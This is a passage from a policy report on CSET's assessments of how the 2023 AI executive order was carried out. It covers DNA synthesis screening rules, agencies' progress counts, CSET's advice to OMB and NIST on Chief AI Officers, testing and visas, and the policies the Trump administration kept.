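The screening rule lasted only briefly after the order that created it ended. The requirement for federally funded researchers was due to take effect on April 26, 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*. On April 7, Batalis and Venkatram returned to the subject in an op-ed for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. CSET's notice, *How to stop bioterrorists from buying dangerous DNA* (2025), describes the op-ed as a discussion of the complexities and challenges of screening DNA orders.

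On May 5, nine days after the rule's start date, Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety and security of biological research, which told OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. Hopkins writes that Trump's order renewed the funding condition from Biden's, while *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes the earlier requirements as "countermanded" and the future of screening as uncertain. Both descriptions are accurate, since Trump kept the principle of tying research money to screening but left the framework for applying it in doubt. His order also went further than Biden's on the gap that Batalis and Venkatram had identified. As ARI's *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) notes, it called for legislative proposals within 180 days, including for work without federal funding.

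OSTP missed the 90-day deadline by 15 months. The White House released a National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on November 5, 2026, to take effect in phases until October 2027. Two publications explain how it differs from the 2024 framework: *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security group, and *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, from CITI Program, a provider of research-compliance training.

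| Issue | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences of concern | Based on agents the government already regulates, with a new definition due in October 2026 | NIST maintains the list and the method for deciding what belongs on it |
| Updating | Agencies review the definition before October 2026 | A review of the whole policy at least every four years |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Covered | Covered, and a machine must refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised |
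| Checks on suppliers | Mainly the suppliers' own statements | NIST verifies the screening, and HHS publishes a list of approved suppliers |
| Buyers without federal funding | Encouraged, not required | Encouraged, not required |

Researchers who violate the new policy can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution.

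王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a China Science Daily article based on reporting by the journal Science, collected reactions from American specialists. Drew Endy of Stanford University considered the move from voluntary screening to verified screening real progress, but worried that NIST had a great deal to do in a short time without assured funding. CSET's staff had raised much the same concern about NIST's resources in November 2023. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology noted that the policy covers only researchers with federal funding, and hoped it would lead companies to screen all their customers.

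NTI thinks that suppliers with both kinds of customer may do so, but that those with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost. Batalis and Venkatram's main criticism therefore still applied three years after they made it, and it had gained support. In June 2026, life scientists, technologists and former White House officials signed GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), which calls for mandatory screening. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that the signatories included some members of the industry's screening consortium. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, were pending in November 2026. NTI wants Congress to combine them into one law that covers every supplier, whoever the buyer is.

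## How CSET judged the implementation, from the first 90 days to the revocation

The order's first big group of deadlines fell on January 28, 2024, 90 days after Biden signed it. Three days later, CSET held its online "AI Executive Order Report Card" with three of its researchers. Luke Koslosky worked on workforce policy, Heather Frase on assessing AI systems, and Jack Corrigan on American innovation and competitiveness.

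### The report card

Koslosky told the audience that no provision was overdue, according to The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper. Of 38 tasks he had looked at, agencies had finished 11 and were still working on 25 that were not yet due. The other two concerned immigration. He found them hard to judge without talking to embassies overseas, so he could not rule out that they were overdue.

The 38 tasks were only part of the order. Koslosky had described them earlier in the event, but The Hoya did not report what they covered. They may have been the workforce tasks, since the workforce was his field and his other comments were about hiring. If so, his count is weak evidence about model testing, biosecurity or developers' reports.

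His main criticism was that the order did not properly define the "AI talent" it told agencies to recruit. Agencies had their own lists of AI skills and roles, and the definition was least clear for non-technical staff, whom the order called "AI-enabling talent". Without a common definition, it is hard to tell whether a hiring drive has worked.

Corrigan singled out the provisions on critical infrastructure, such as power and transport. These provisions set a timetable for assessing the risks of AI, directed the responsible agencies to build NIST's risk framework into their safety guidelines, and laid out a path to making those guidelines binding where necessary. Frase thought most of the order lacked such a path. Many of its directives were "telling people to make plans or to develop guidance", she said, and carrying out those plans was a further step that needed funding. She saw this as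 a limit of executive orders in general rather than a fault in this one.

Frase's point also applies to Koslosky's numbers. An agency that publishes guidance on time has completed its task even if nobody follows the guidance.

Corrigan thought the order showed that the government wanted to steer AI through tools such as competition policy, regulation and technical standards. He did not think the White House was trying to take control of AI innovation back from companies. He said the private sector had outspent the government on research and development by about four to one since the early 1980s, and probably by more in AI.

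### Why the 90-day counts differ

The White House announced at the 90-day mark that agencies had reported completing every action due by then. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) checked that claim against evidence available by February 8.

| Who counted | Tasks counted | Complete | In progress | Unclear or unverified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House | All actions due within 90 days | All | None | None |
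| Stanford HAI | 21 requirements due within 90 days | 11 | 8 | 2 |
| Koslosky | 38 tasks, including 25 not yet due | 11 | 25 | 2 |

The White House relied on what agencies reported. Stanford HAI called a requirement "implemented" only if it found enough public evidence beyond the White House's fact sheet. It used "in progress" for work that was partly done, unclear or inherently ongoing. For example, the State Department had started a pilot to renew some visas inside the United States, but the order also called for enough future visa appointments for AI experts, so Stanford HAI did not count the work as finished. This was probably one of the immigration tasks that Koslosky could not judge.

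The Stanford researchers confirmed some progress on 19 of the 21 requirements. Outsiders could not check the other two, so the White House may have been right about them. One claim the researchers could not verify was that the Transportation Department had set up a new working group and asked several advisory bodies for advice on AI.

There were good reasons for some of the secrecy. Nine agencies had sent Homeland Security their assessments of AI risks in critical infrastructure, the first step in the process Corrigan admired. Homeland Security did not publish the details, and Stanford HAI accepted that publishing them could endanger national security. Overall, Stanford HAI found the government far more open about this order than about earlier AI orders.

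Koslosky and Stanford HAI both counted 11 completed tasks, but this doesn't show that they agreed, because they were counting different sets. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, later examined 13 AI management and talent requirements due in March 2024 and found all of them fully implemented, which supports Koslosky's optimism, at least on staffing and management. Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, cite the GAO's result but note that outside researchers had more trouble verifying the government's progress.

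### CSET's advice to OMB

CSET also tried to influence agencies' work while it was under way. On December 5, 2023, it commented on OMB's draft memo on how agencies should govern their own use of AI. On March 28, 2024, OMB Director Young signed the final version, known as M-24-10, under the title *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

OMB received 208 submissions and explained its response to them in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). It grouped them by theme and referred to "some commenters" or "many commenters", so it is difficult to trace any change to CSET. The final memo can still be compared with what CSET wanted.

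| CSET's advice | OMB's final position |
|---|---|
| At large agencies, the Chief AI Officer should not hold another major post | Agencies may pick an existing official, such as the chief information officer, who has significant AI expertise |
| Chief AI Officers should take part in reviews of technology spending, and perhaps approve new AI projects | They advise the chief financial officer on resources and help set up controls against AI that breaks the memo's rules |
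| Agencies should start from what they need, not from hype about AI | Agencies must decide on evidence whether AI suits a task, as the draft already required |
| Agencies should record how data was collected and prepared, what it is assumed to represent, and what is missing | Agencies must report on the origin and preparation of data, among other things |
| Public inventories of AI uses should rate each use's risk | Inventories must identify uses that affect rights or safety and describe the risks |
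| OMB should supply template language for contracts | OMB left contracts to a separate memo |

CSET gave an example of why assumptions about data matter. An agency might use people's healthcare spending to measure their healthcare needs. That works only if everyone seeks care at the same rate, because people who avoid doctors would otherwise look healthier than they are.

OMB also gave agencies more time for basic risk management, moving the deadline from August 1, 2024 in the draft to December 1. CSET had called the timelines aggressive, and many other commenters had objected to the August deadline.

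The biggest disagreement was over the Chief AI Officers. CSET thought their duties were so broad that one person or a small team might struggle to carry them out, and that officers without clear authority over budgets or approvals might be unable to stop risky uses of AI. It wanted to ban "dual-hatting", or giving the job to someone who already had another major role, at the 24 large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act. OMB replied to similar comments that its rules had to suit agencies of very different sizes and budgets. That is a weak answer to CSET's proposal, which already exempted small agencies, though it would be a fair answer to a ban covering every agency.

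CSET also wanted agencies to use their existing data or technology boards instead of creating new ones for AI. OMB required large agencies to convene senior officials on AI within 60 days. Some other agencies later set up AI boards voluntarily, and Wang and colleagues found that several adapted existing bodies, much as CSET had suggested.

### Advice on testing and on visas

In its February 2, 2024 response to NIST, CSET (2024) argued that red-teaming should go beyond typing difficult prompts into a model and also examine the larger system around the model, how people interact with it, and the setting in which an organisation uses it. For example, a model that seems safe alone might leak sensitive data once someone connects it to a database. For the most advanced models and for safety-critical systems, CSET recommended three rounds of testing: one by the developer's staff, one designed by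 the developer but carried out by outside experts, and one run entirely by an independent organisation.

CSET suggested choosing testers to suit the risk being tested. Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks would include weapons specialists, so that the tests could show whether a model is dangerous only when experts use it. Tests for discriminatory answers would include people from the groups those answers might harm.

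CSET also asked NIST, as it had asked OMB, to take the reporting of AI incidents seriously. It thought the country would need several reporting systems because each has weaknesses:

- Mandatory reports are consistent, but they can be a burden and may not suit new kinds of incident.
- Voluntary reports are more flexible, but companies may leave out embarrassing information.
- Reports from members of the public can start quickly and catch unexpected harms, but their quality varies most.

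It warned against judging an incident only by how badly it hurts each person. A fault that does slight harm to millions of people over a long period may deserve as much attention as a dramatic failure.

Some of CSET's advice went well beyond NIST's tasks. CSET proposed an international AI body that would publicly name countries and companies, modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. NIST writes voluntary standards and could not create such a body, so the proposal was really for the US government as a whole.

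CSET's comment on H-1B visas also asked for changes that the agency receiving it could not make. Koslosky (2023), who compiled the comment, noted that companies with active AI programmes had hired more than 34,000 workers on these visas from 2015 to 2018. Congress limits the number of new visas each year, and the limit does not rise with the economy or the demand for workers. He wanted exemptions from the limit for AI researchers, entrepreneurs and graduates of top US programmes, but the immigration agency could only ask Congress for them.

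His other suggestions were within the agency's power. He supported a proposal to make clear that a job qualifies if it "normally" requires a bachelor's degree, even if it doesn't always require one. He also wanted officials to give more weight to skills and experience than to the name of a degree, since many AI specialists have studied physics, philosophy or linguistics. At the panel, he similarly complained that the government lacked a clear idea of who counted as AI talent.

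CSET wanted to make such hiring easier, but in September 2025 Trump raised the H-1B application fee to $100,000. CSET's *Trump’s $100K H-1B visa fee rattles Silicon Valley* (2025) records that Koslosky discussed the decision with The Hill, a Washington newspaper.

### The verdict after the revocation

CSET gave its broadest judgment in its policy.ai newsletter on February 20, 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order. It reported that agencies had completed the "vast majority" of the tasks, so the revocation had little immediate effect. The main ongoing requirement that ended was reporting by developers. Other remnants of the order, including dozens of Chief AI Officers, would take "more deliberate action to undo".

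The newsletter mistakenly described two of Trump's orders as a single order that revoked Biden's and called for an AI Action Plan. Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148, signed on January 20, as GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains. Executive Order 14179, signed on January 23, called for the plan and for changes to two OMB memos, M-24-10 and M-24-18, the second of which covers buying AI. It also started a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order.

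The correction strengthens CSET's argument. The first order removed the instructions but left the agencies' finished work in place, and the second only started the process of deciding what to keep.

CSET's "vast majority" is plausible, since most of the deadlines had passed and the White House had said that agencies missed none. It is also imprecise, because CSET gave no count and its tracker's data were more than nine months old. There were important exceptions, such as the reporting duty, which still depended on a mandatory survey and a rule that BIS had only proposed.

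### What completed tasks achieved

The Chief AI Officers are a good case for judging how much a completed task achieved. Wang and colleagues, from Stanford and the Administrative Conference of the United States, studied public records from 266 federal agencies up to October 20, 2024, and interviewed some of the officers.

They found a large improvement on earlier orders. Of the 35 largest agencies, 33 had publicly named a Chief AI Officer, and 30 had published either a plan for complying with OMB's memo or a statement that they did not use AI covered by it. Under a 2019 order from Trump's first term, only 5 of 40 agencies had published the required plans. Only 80 of all 266 agencies had publicly named an officer, but many of the rest were parts of larger departments, and it was unclear whether each part needed its own officer.

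Of the 80 officers, 71 already had another senior job, which CSET had wanted large agencies to avoid. Officers at larger agencies told the researchers that a full-time post would have advantages, because questions from Congress, auditors and the press took up so much time. Some others thought a combined role made better use of resources at small agencies. The interviews support both CSET's worry about combined roles and its decision to limit the ban to large agencies, though they don't show how much harm combined roles did.

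Frase's warning about money also proved correct. About 65 percent of agencies did not specifically include AI funding in their 2025 budget requests, although uncertainty about the budget may explain part of that. Those that did requested an average of $270,000 to support their Chief AI Officers, excluding the Defense Department's request for $435 million. The Commerce Department described AI governance as "broadly unfunded".

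The plans varied widely. Of the 42 agencies that published one, 25 reported having internal guidance on generative AI, but only 14 described safeguards and only nine explained how they worked. The Social Security Administration had blocked most employees from outside generative AI services, while the State Department required a person to review everything these tools produced. Some agencies may have had safeguards they did not mention, since OMB did not require the plans to cover every part of its memo. The deadline for basic risk management was also six weeks away when the researchers stopped collecting data. Even so, their figures show why a published plan is poor evidence that an agency has its risks under control.

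### What Trump's administration kept

CSET was right that eliminating the Chief AI Officers would take a deliberate decision, and the Trump administration decided to keep them. Trump's January 23 order gave OMB 60 days to revise the two Biden memos, and OMB replaced both slightly late, in April 2025. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) found more continuity than change. OMB gave agencies without a Chief AI Officer 60 days to name one, and it kept the officers' council, the agency boards and the inventories of AI uses.

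The new rules merge the old categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into one, "high-impact AI". Agencies must still test such systems before using them, assess their effects, monitor them and allow for human intervention, but the deadline moved from December 2024 to April 2026. OMB also dropped election infrastructure from its list of examples. CSET had wanted the Biden memo to treat that use more strictly, with user testing and public comment.

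Even where the rules stayed in place, agencies might not have the staff to carry them out. The same issue of policy.ai reported that the National Science Foundation had fired 168 workers and that NIST expected to lose 497. Both agencies had major roles under Biden's order, and these cuts may have affected their work more than the revocation did.

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, and CSET built another tracker to show which agencies were responsible for the plan's more than 90 recommendations. About four months later, CSET analyst Jessica Ji warned in a post by CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory that NIST's new Center for AI Standards and Innovation might struggle to do all the work the plan gave it.
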